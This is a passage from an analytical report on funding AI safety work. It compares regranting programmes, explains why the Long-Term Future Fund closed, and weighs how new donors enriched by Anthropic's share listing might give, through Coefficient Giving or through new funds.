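| People with budgets | Over 100 | 22 | About 40 |
| Budget each | $100,000 to a few million | $50,000 to $400,000 | About $400,000 to $500,000 |
| Grants made | 168, worth $31 million, by mid-June | 331, worth $5.1 million | No total in the programme's rules |
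| Speed | Usually approved within 72 hours | Days | A week at best, with no fixed limit |
| Later assessment | Staff's early impressions | Reviews of selected grants | Evaluators value each grant in the next main round |

### Would the Future Fund's grantees have found money anyway?

Akash Wasil argued in the 2023 Facebook thread that many of the Future Fund's grantees would never have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Others thought the LTFF would have funded them.

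One case fits his claim well. A regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The Future Fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

In its only detailed update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) judged that it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors chose. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and most of the interesting ones came from people already working in its areas or involved in effective altruism. However, the call lasted only three weeks, and one commenter doubted that anyone with a full-time job could plan a new project in that time.

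However, the LTFF might have known about projects that the Future Fund had not heard of. Many of the regrants were the kind the LTFF made, such as $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's AI safety research and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer projects. A commenter under the update urged people who wanted to train in AI safety to apply to the LTFF, which could assess them better than most individual regrantors could.

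The LTFF might have funded a student who never thought to ask, so both sides could be right about the same person. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Wasil blamed funders for forgetting how little outsiders know about what they can apply for. He suggested the LTFF hire someone sociable to go out and help people think of projects.

The LTFF also lacked the money to replace the programme. The 11 largest regrants, including $5 million for the research company Ought, made up $23 million of the $31 million. The other 157 came to about $9 million (the totals don't match exactly because the published figures are rounded), roughly what the LTFF gave away in the year to March 2023. The LTFF could have paid for some of them, but paying for all of them would have meant doubling its spending or rejecting other applicants.

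Wasil's claim is plausible for many of the small grants, but nobody has shown how many it is true for. The update does not report whether recipients had applied for funding elsewhere or planned to.

The regrantors seem to have added more by finding projects than by judging them differently. Future Fund staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. That leaves roughly $6 million that depended on a regrantor's judgement.

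More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. A list of 100 regrantors therefore overstates how many people were looking for projects. Staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on the programme as on the open call, but that comparison leaves out the regrantors' hours.

### Manifund's best grants

Manifund says it began with about $1.9 million and received 60 requests for funding in a month. It posts every regrant publicly, usually with the regrantor's reasons, so outsiders can see much more about its grants than they could about the Future Fund's.

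Its most successful grant went to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues, who wanted to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and knew more about him than he could have learned from an application. Hubinger and three other regrantors gave the group $143,200 in 2023. Hoogland says the grant was their first research funding and let them start months earlier. They founded an organisation called Timaeus, won $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and later merged with Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving granted $160 million.

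Manifund treats that growth like the rising value of a startup. By its calculation, the $143,000 stake would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting budget to date. But the figure measures later fundraising, and Coefficient's confidence in Resolution doesn't show how much safer AI has become. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote after joining Manifund, Jesse Richardson thought the group would probably have found other money anyway. If so, the regrantors should get credit only for the months they saved it.

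Some smaller grants may have mattered more to the recipients. In 2023 Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long, instead of applying for jobs, could study whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about $38,000. Becker argued at the time that donors avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

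These grants come from a list of six successes that Manifund compiled for a fundraising post, using an AI system's ranking of its past grants. The six grants total about $741,000, a seventh of what Manifund's regrantors have given. A few successes can justify a programme that bets on rare ones, but the list doesn't show how many of the other projects achieved nothing.

Richardson also picked out three grants as poor fits for regranting: $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, $250,000 to a magazine now called AI Frontiers, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, noticed that such grants were large, came from one very busy regrantor and went to organisations that already had plenty of money. The regrantor behind the SaferAI grant defended it, partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

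Regrantors in the 2025 programme gave $2 million, of which $865,000 went to five projects, according to Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give*. The largest share, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Three of the five, Forethought, Lightcone and Apart Research, were already established. If regrantors mostly fund well-known organisations, they offer little that an ordinary donor could not.

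Five regrantors supported Forethought, but they may not have judged it independently. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* reports that two regrantors added funding for Timaeus after seeing Hubinger's endorsement.

### Grading the Speculators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund assesses its Speculation Grants more systematically. It raises or lowers the budgets of the people who make them, called Speculators, depending on what evaluators in the next S-process round think of their choices.

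SFF gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. In the next round, evaluators value each dollar of the grant against the best dollar in the round, which counts as $1. They decide that her $50,000 was worth $33,000 on that scale. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the programme, then decides how much to put back into all the Speculators' budgets. If that comes to three times the total assessed value of their grants, Alice's new budget is:

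*$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000*

Alice's budget would have grown with a multiplier of 3 even if evaluators had valued the grant at only $17,000, while with a multiplier of 1 a perfect grant would only have restored what she spent. So the programme's combined budget grew from $4 million to about $20 million mainly because Tallinn was willing to expand it, and this growth is weak evidence that the grants were good.

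The scores also come too early to measure results, because evaluators judge within months. A Speculator can do well by predicting what they will like. SFF lets Speculators fund things the evaluators will probably dislike, but their budgets will shrink if they do. Over time, that should give the most money to Speculators who agree with the evaluators, which weakens the case for having 40 separate judges.

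For many grantees, a Speculation Grant brings money sooner without increasing the total. If Alice makes a $50,000 Speculation Grant to an institute and the main round later recommends $120,000, the institute gets another $70,000, for the same total it would have received without her grant. If the round recommends only $20,000, the institute keeps the $50,000, and Alice has added $30,000.

Speculators also control who reaches the main round. A Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant consideration in that round, and according to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one. An applicant unknown to all 40 Speculators may never reach the evaluators.

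### Why did the Long-Term Future Fund close?

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the obvious place for small applicants with no connections to seek funding. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) deliberately used part-time managers because it wanted judges who spent most of their week doing research or policy work or running organisations, as its grantees did. In 2023 it announced a spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, but in November 2026 the new fund's website still listed no grants. The LTFF remained within EA Funds.

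The fund had slowed sharply before it closed. It gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but its public database shows only 20 grants totalling $1.2 million in 2025. Its last full grant report covers the period to March 2024. When the managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back, the fund still had about $3.7 million, or three years of grants at the 2025 rate. Unless most of that money had only just arrived, lack of funds can't explain the slowdown.

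EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by an outgoing manager, gives several reasons for his departure, with a warning that his colleagues might not share them all. He wrote that other grantmakers now ran large programmes for the people the LTFF used to support, and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

He also complained of friction with CEA. The grants that excited him most were often legally awkward, because they went to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy. They took a disproportionate amount of time and put CEA at risk, so he began to consider only grants it could comfortably handle. A fund with its own managers and donors can therefore still depend on the organisation that signs the contracts. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable and did not expect it to cause the next team the same trouble.

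Finally, he doubted that a shortage of evaluation time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice important ideas that others had missed, and argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work or building organisations to develop such insight. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

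The LTFF's last years suggest that grantmakers' time also matters, at least for small grants, and he accepted that small grants benefit from dedicated staff. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and promises open applications, fast decisions and quarterly reports. It mostly makes grants below $150,000, because it believes a first $25,000 often determines whether someone tries an idea.

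EA Funds changed the name because the old fund's record reflected the judgement of people who were leaving. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says it relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023 but has not yet evaluated the new fund. By 1 November 2026 none of the new fund's grants were public. On its application form, the fund quoted six to eight weeks for a decision but warned of longer waits.

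BlueDot Impact has meanwhile become a much bigger source of small grants. By the same date it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. It reported average decision times of five days for its quickest grants and 12 days for grants to people changing careers.

### Grants to friends

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he could judge him well but might also have wanted to help him. Regranting relies on personal knowledge, so a rule against funding acquaintances would remove much of its value.

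The three programmes guard against favouritism differently. Future Fund staff screened each grant for conflicts of interest but did not publish the list of regrantors. Some readers of the fund's update wanted the list published, while others said this would bring regrantors a flood of requests and flattery. One former grantmaker had quit grantmaking partly because of the flattery. Regrantors avoid that pressure when their names are secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether a grant went to a regrantor's friend.

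Manifund relies on openness about conflicts of interest. Thomas Larsen noted his conflict when he gave $10,000 to Lightcone in 2025, and when Lauren Mangla gave it $50,000, she disclosed that her employer worked with Lightcone. Disclosure does not stop a grant, though. Dan Hendrycks gave the $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought the money was well spent but pointed out that a donor who admired Hendrycks's own work could have given to his organisation directly.

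Hendrycks objected that the magazine was only weeks old. He said a fairer example was an earlier grant of his with similar features, which funded a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. Manifund later listed that grant among its six successes. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a grant more closely, but it doesn't make the project bad.

At SFF, a Speculator who is also an evaluator does not help score her own grant, but her friends among the evaluators still do.

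Some grantees have also become regrantors. Regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research in 2023, and its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was a regrantor by 2025. Manifund says many of that year's regrantors had started as grantees. Former grantees know what a new project needs, but they may also feel loyal to the people who backed them. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund wrote that much of the dissatisfaction with funding came from how hard it was to get money without connections in the San Francisco Bay Area. She regretted that the programme had so few regrantors in Britain.

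When the LTFF sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, where some LTFF managers are evaluators, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader welcomed the waiver but replied that bias in who got the grants mattered more, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

A programme could distinguish favouritism from useful knowledge by comparing the results of its grants to acquaintances and its grants to strangers. The grants to acquaintances should do better if regrantors know their friends' abilities. If those grants do worse, regrantors have probably held their friends to a lower standard.

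### The applicants nobody followed

None of the programmes' reviews described here compares funded projects with rejected ones. A commenter on the Future Fund's update proposed waiting a few years and then comparing applicants who had scored just above the funding line with those who had scored just below it.

The Future Fund partly randomised who got a budget and who could only recommend grants, so it could have tested whether freedom to spend led to better choices. It planned a systematic review when the trial ended in autumn 2022, but FTX went bankrupt that November.

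In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished giving $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. In two years, someone could ask the funded projects and the endorsed but unfunded ones what they had done. The funded projects may have been stronger to begin with, but the answers would show how many of the others had found money elsewhere.

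## Should new donors give through the largest funder or pay for new ones?

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of what they own, and some of that money will probably go to AI safety. These donors could give it to Coefficient Giving, expand smaller funds, start new ones or choose grantees themselves.

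### How much money is coming, and when?

Anthropic said in October that roughly 20% of its shares would serve the "public good", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Four promises seem to make up most of that. The table shows their value in billions of dollars at the sale price of $83 a share and at $73, the low that onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) reported eight days after trading began.

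| Promise | At $83 a share | At $73 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity | 112 | 99 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company | 71 | 62 |
| Anthropic's matching of employees' pledges | 46 | 40 |
| Employees' own pledges | 20 | 18 |
| Sum | 249 | 219 |

The founders' $112 billion figure comes from an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The other rows adjust a TechCrunch estimate, based on a share price of about $95 and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The $10 fall in the share price cut the value of the promises by about $30 billion, which is 16 times what all the organisations on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

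The founders' pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The Public Benefit Fund will belong to Anthropic, which has suggested that it might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups such as people whose jobs AI changes.

Only the employees' giving has clearly begun. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate, and one for each share from staff offered jobs on or after 17 May 2024. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that Anthropic spent $2 billion on matching the shares that staff donated in August. At those rates, staff must have given between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion themselves. Together, the gifts and the match exceed the AI safety field's expected giving for the whole year, but they could go to any cause. Some may also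 be in donor-advised funds, which let donors claim a tax deduction now and recommend grants later.

Most of the rest cannot be sold yet. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes by about mid-May 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring.

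The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's valuation earlier in 2026. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund cites. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts the agreements it approves, not the cash it pays out. The AI resilience programme shares that money with work on curing diseases and support for civil society. The programme has three publicly named staff and covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

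Also, only part of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety. The Associated Press report describes charities preparing for gifts to global health, cash transfers and animal welfare, and the US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will give to a savings programme for children, though TechCrunch's interviews suggested that AI safety research would be among the main beneficiaries. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match all the funding expected for the field in 2026.

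### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient Giving

In July 2026, Jack Lewars argued that it would be better to have two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size in 2027 than one twice as big. Lewars advises major donors for a living and runs a small global health fund, so he could gain if donors looked beyond the largest funder. He acknowledges this and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

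He judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. He thinks Coefficient's grantees often have no such alternative. He also argues that clever people catch more of each other's mistakes if they work in separate organisations, and that one team is unlikely to suit every size of grant. A project that needs $100,000 before its savings run out can't wait for the level of vetting that a $100 million grant needs.

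Lewars also doubts that Coefficient and GiveWell can grow fast enough. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $1 billion and GiveWell $418 million. He thinks neither is likely to grow fivefold in two years, which would bring their combined total to about $7 billion. As a very rough rule, he distrusts any large organisation that says it can more than double in a year, so he puts their combined limit at $2.8 billion. He fears that any money beyond their capacity would go unspent for years.

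But $2.8 billion is the limit after only one year of growth. If both organisations doubled twice, they would reach $5.7 billion, not far below the figure he considers out of reach. Coefficient's AI commitments are also growing faster than his rule allows, and are on track to almost triple in 2026. Coefficient as a whole may not be able to grow that quickly, though, because a single programme can borrow staff and management time from the rest of an organisation.

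The larger the share of new money that goes to AI safety, the more the limit matters. If the founders spent their $112 billion evenly over ten years, they would give $11.2 billion a year, and Coefficient would have to double in size almost four times to handle all of it. If only a tenth went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to it in 2026. Coefficient might be able to handle that extra money by doubling once more.

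Lewars uses Warren Buffett as a cautionary example. In 2006 Buffett promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation, and many people praised him for putting results before ego. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have brought more varied judgement and better protection against scandal. Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason. The example shows that a large donor's trust in someone else's foundation may not last, but nobody can know how good the grants from Buffett's own foundation would have been.

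Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, seems to accept part of the argument. In a public discussion in late July, quoted by KSL, he said that Coefficient might grow a lot but that there was plenty of room for others. "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role," he said.

This was a forecast, not a promise to limit Coefficient's growth. Coefficient is also expanding its advice to other philanthropists, and on 30 October it announced a managing director for that work. It could therefore influence a good deal of money it doesn't handle itself.

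### What would a rival funder cost?

Lewars's thought experiment assumes that the second Coefficient Giving is as good as the first. A real donor has to compare an experienced team with people who may never have made an AI grant. Lewars concedes that new foundations would probably choose grants less well in the short term, and that running several organisations costs more than running one.

Weaker judgement may still be worth accepting if the experienced team has a long queue. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good if Coefficient spends it today, but Coefficient won't have the staff to spend it for two years, while a new fund could spend it now and do 8 units. If the value of money to the field falls by 5% a year, the delayed dollar will do 9 units, so waiting is better. If the value falls by 20% a year, the delayed dollar will do only 6.4, so the new fund is better. The two choices are equal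 when the value falls by about 11% a year.

People who expect advanced AI within a few years tend to think donations lose value quickly if delayed, because political opportunities pass and new organisations need time to earn trust. People who expect it much later have more reason to wait for the better grantmaker.

A new funder may also take staff from an old one, since experienced grantmakers are scarce. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its life sciences work. In July 2026 it also recruited Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. By 1 November Schmidt had named no successor, and had announced no winners from two calls for AI safety proposals that it had planned to decide by the end of the summer, according to Manifund. Belinsky's departure may not have caused the delay, but the risk of such delays is an argument against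 paying for new funders.

Hiring from the same circle would also reproduce its blind spots. Lewars replies that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. They would bring different assumptions, and many have experience managing grants. Most would still have to learn how to judge AI safety research, and they might begin by asking the same experts as everyone else.

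Separate funders sometimes pay for the same thing without knowing it. If two of them each give $10 million to a group that can use only $10 million, half the money will sit idle until the group grows. They can avoid this by telling each other their plans, which takes staff time. They could share only the names of grantees and the amounts, and keep their opinions private so that their judgements stay more independent.

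Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, perhaps one for each Anthropic founder plus a few enlarged funds, and thinks such a small group would be fairly well protected from the unilateralist's curse. Having so few funders gives little protection by itself. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one funder backs the project worth −1 would rise from 58% with five independent funders to 91% with fourteen. If all fourteen share their estimates and move halfway towards the average, the chance falls to about a third. Lewars's argument therefore relies mainly on his other assumption, that the funders would share their assessments.

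### Would the new donors be different?

The Anthropic donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on shares in OpenAI, a close competitor. If each of Anthropic's seven founders set up a foundation and kept its shares, a grantee that all seven supported would still be in trouble if Anthropic failed. The founders could reduce this risk by selling shares and buying other assets, but not by giving the shares to a charity that keeps them. One advantage of this dependence is that these donors will be richest when AI companies are thriving, which may be when safety work is most urgent.

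The donors' opinions may vary more than their investments. Dagens PS reports that the *Financial Times* counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and around half take part in its donation matching, so most of those who do have not taken that pledge.

But the people with the most to give may be more alike. TechCrunch's estimates imply that Anthropic will add about $2.30 for each dollar its employees have pledged. Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for the rest, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from the longer-serving group. Many of them probably joined because they agreed with Anthropic's approach to safety, which is to build the most advanced AI systems while trying to make them safe.

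Critics expect this approach to shape what the donors fund. Months before the share sale, one warned that the money would pay for technical research that suits AI companies. The same critic expected little to go to campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and expected people who consider Anthropic reckless to lose influence in the field.

This could happen even if every donor were sincere. If a new law lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the founders' pledges would be worth $1.1 billion less. A founder who planned to give everything away would have less money for every other cause. He might still support the law if he thought it would prevent a disaster, but he would need to be more confident of that than a donor with no shares.

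The Public Benefit Fund has a similar incentive. It may receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's valuation rises by half, if the board agrees. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The fund therefore can't use that equity to lobby for laws that help Anthropic or to support campaigns for laws that would restrain the company.

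Some of the donors also control Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his review of the company's share prospectus, that the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Employees get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no votes.

The donors can reply that they were interested in charity before they were wealthy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, recalls that as doctoral students he and Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, discussed which causes did the most good. That makes the pledges less likely to be just publicity, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

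One writer on AI safety funding replied to the critic and agreed that most of the Anthropic money would probably go to technical research. She thought this research was still worth funding, but urged other donors to support political advocacy instead. A donor without AI shares could follow her advice by moving money from research that Anthropic's staff are happy to fund to groups that criticise AI companies. This only works if the field keeps enough donors without AI shares.

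### Keeping some money independent

The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. Its grantees can therefore criticise Anthropic or support stricter laws without receiving Anthropic's money through Astralis. But Astralis gives up the largest new source of money in the field. It hopes to make $100 million in grants in 2027 and will have to raise that from other donors.

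Coefficient sometimes buys stakes in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, and it expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. On 22 October it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate all of this equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy is meant to stop Coefficient from profiting when it funds AI policy work that affects those companies.

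Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They did not disclose which non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether its grants depend on Anthropic's success. Coefficient's equity policy also doesn't cover outside donors' personal investments. If Anthropic's staff supplied much of Coefficient's budget, its grantmakers might hesitate to offend them even though Coefficient itself owned no shares.

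### Comparing a donor's options

Each way of giving makes some mistakes less likely and others more likely.

| Option | Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder | Weak grants by beginners, duplicate grants | Good projects lost to a queue or a shared blind spot, greater dependence on one funder |
| Mid-sized fund | Good projects lost because they fall outside the largest funder's remit | Hasty grants if the budget grows faster than the staff |
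| New fund | Whole lines of work going unfunded, if its staff think differently | Weak or harmful grants in the early years, staff shortages at older funds |
| Direct gifts | Missing people whom the donor knows well | Favouritism, funding projects that others rejected for good reasons |

Coefficient is looking for donors who give more than $250,000 a year. A donor who has little time and trusts Coefficient's judgement can benefit from its experience immediately. If she disagrees with its priorities, she can ask for advice on particular grants instead of contributing to a pooled fund.

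Lewars thinks many mid-sized funds could give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of tens of millions. Most would have to hire first. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time staff member, while Coefficient expects to give about $23 million for each person on its AI teams. If a donor increased the smaller fund's budget fivefold and it hired nobody, one person would be responsible for $200 million a year. The donor would do better to fund staff as well as grants.

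Whether a new fund makes sense depends mostly on how much the donor has. If five employees cost $1 million a year, they would take half the budget of someone giving away $2 million a year, but only 1% of a $100 million annual budget. Lewars suggests that anyone planning to give more than $100 million should at least consider starting a fund, preferably with a few others. Anthropic's founders have pledged an average of $16 billion each, or $1.6 billion a year over ten years. Even Coefficient would struggle to absorb several gifts of that size, so the founders will probably need new teams whatever they think of Lewars's other arguments.

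Individual donors can also do things that foundations can't. They can give directly to election campaigns, and they can support lobbying groups with far fewer legal restrictions if they accept that these gifts aren't tax-deductible. US law limits one person's direct gifts to a candidate to about $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined, so a few hundred employees can directly give a candidate far more than one billionaire can.

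Donors can do both, and Lewars advises them to use established grantmakers while helping several others to grow. But a donor who splits her money between Coefficient, a fund that follows Coefficient's advice, and a new foundation run by former Coefficient staff may still be relying on little more than one opinion about what to fund.
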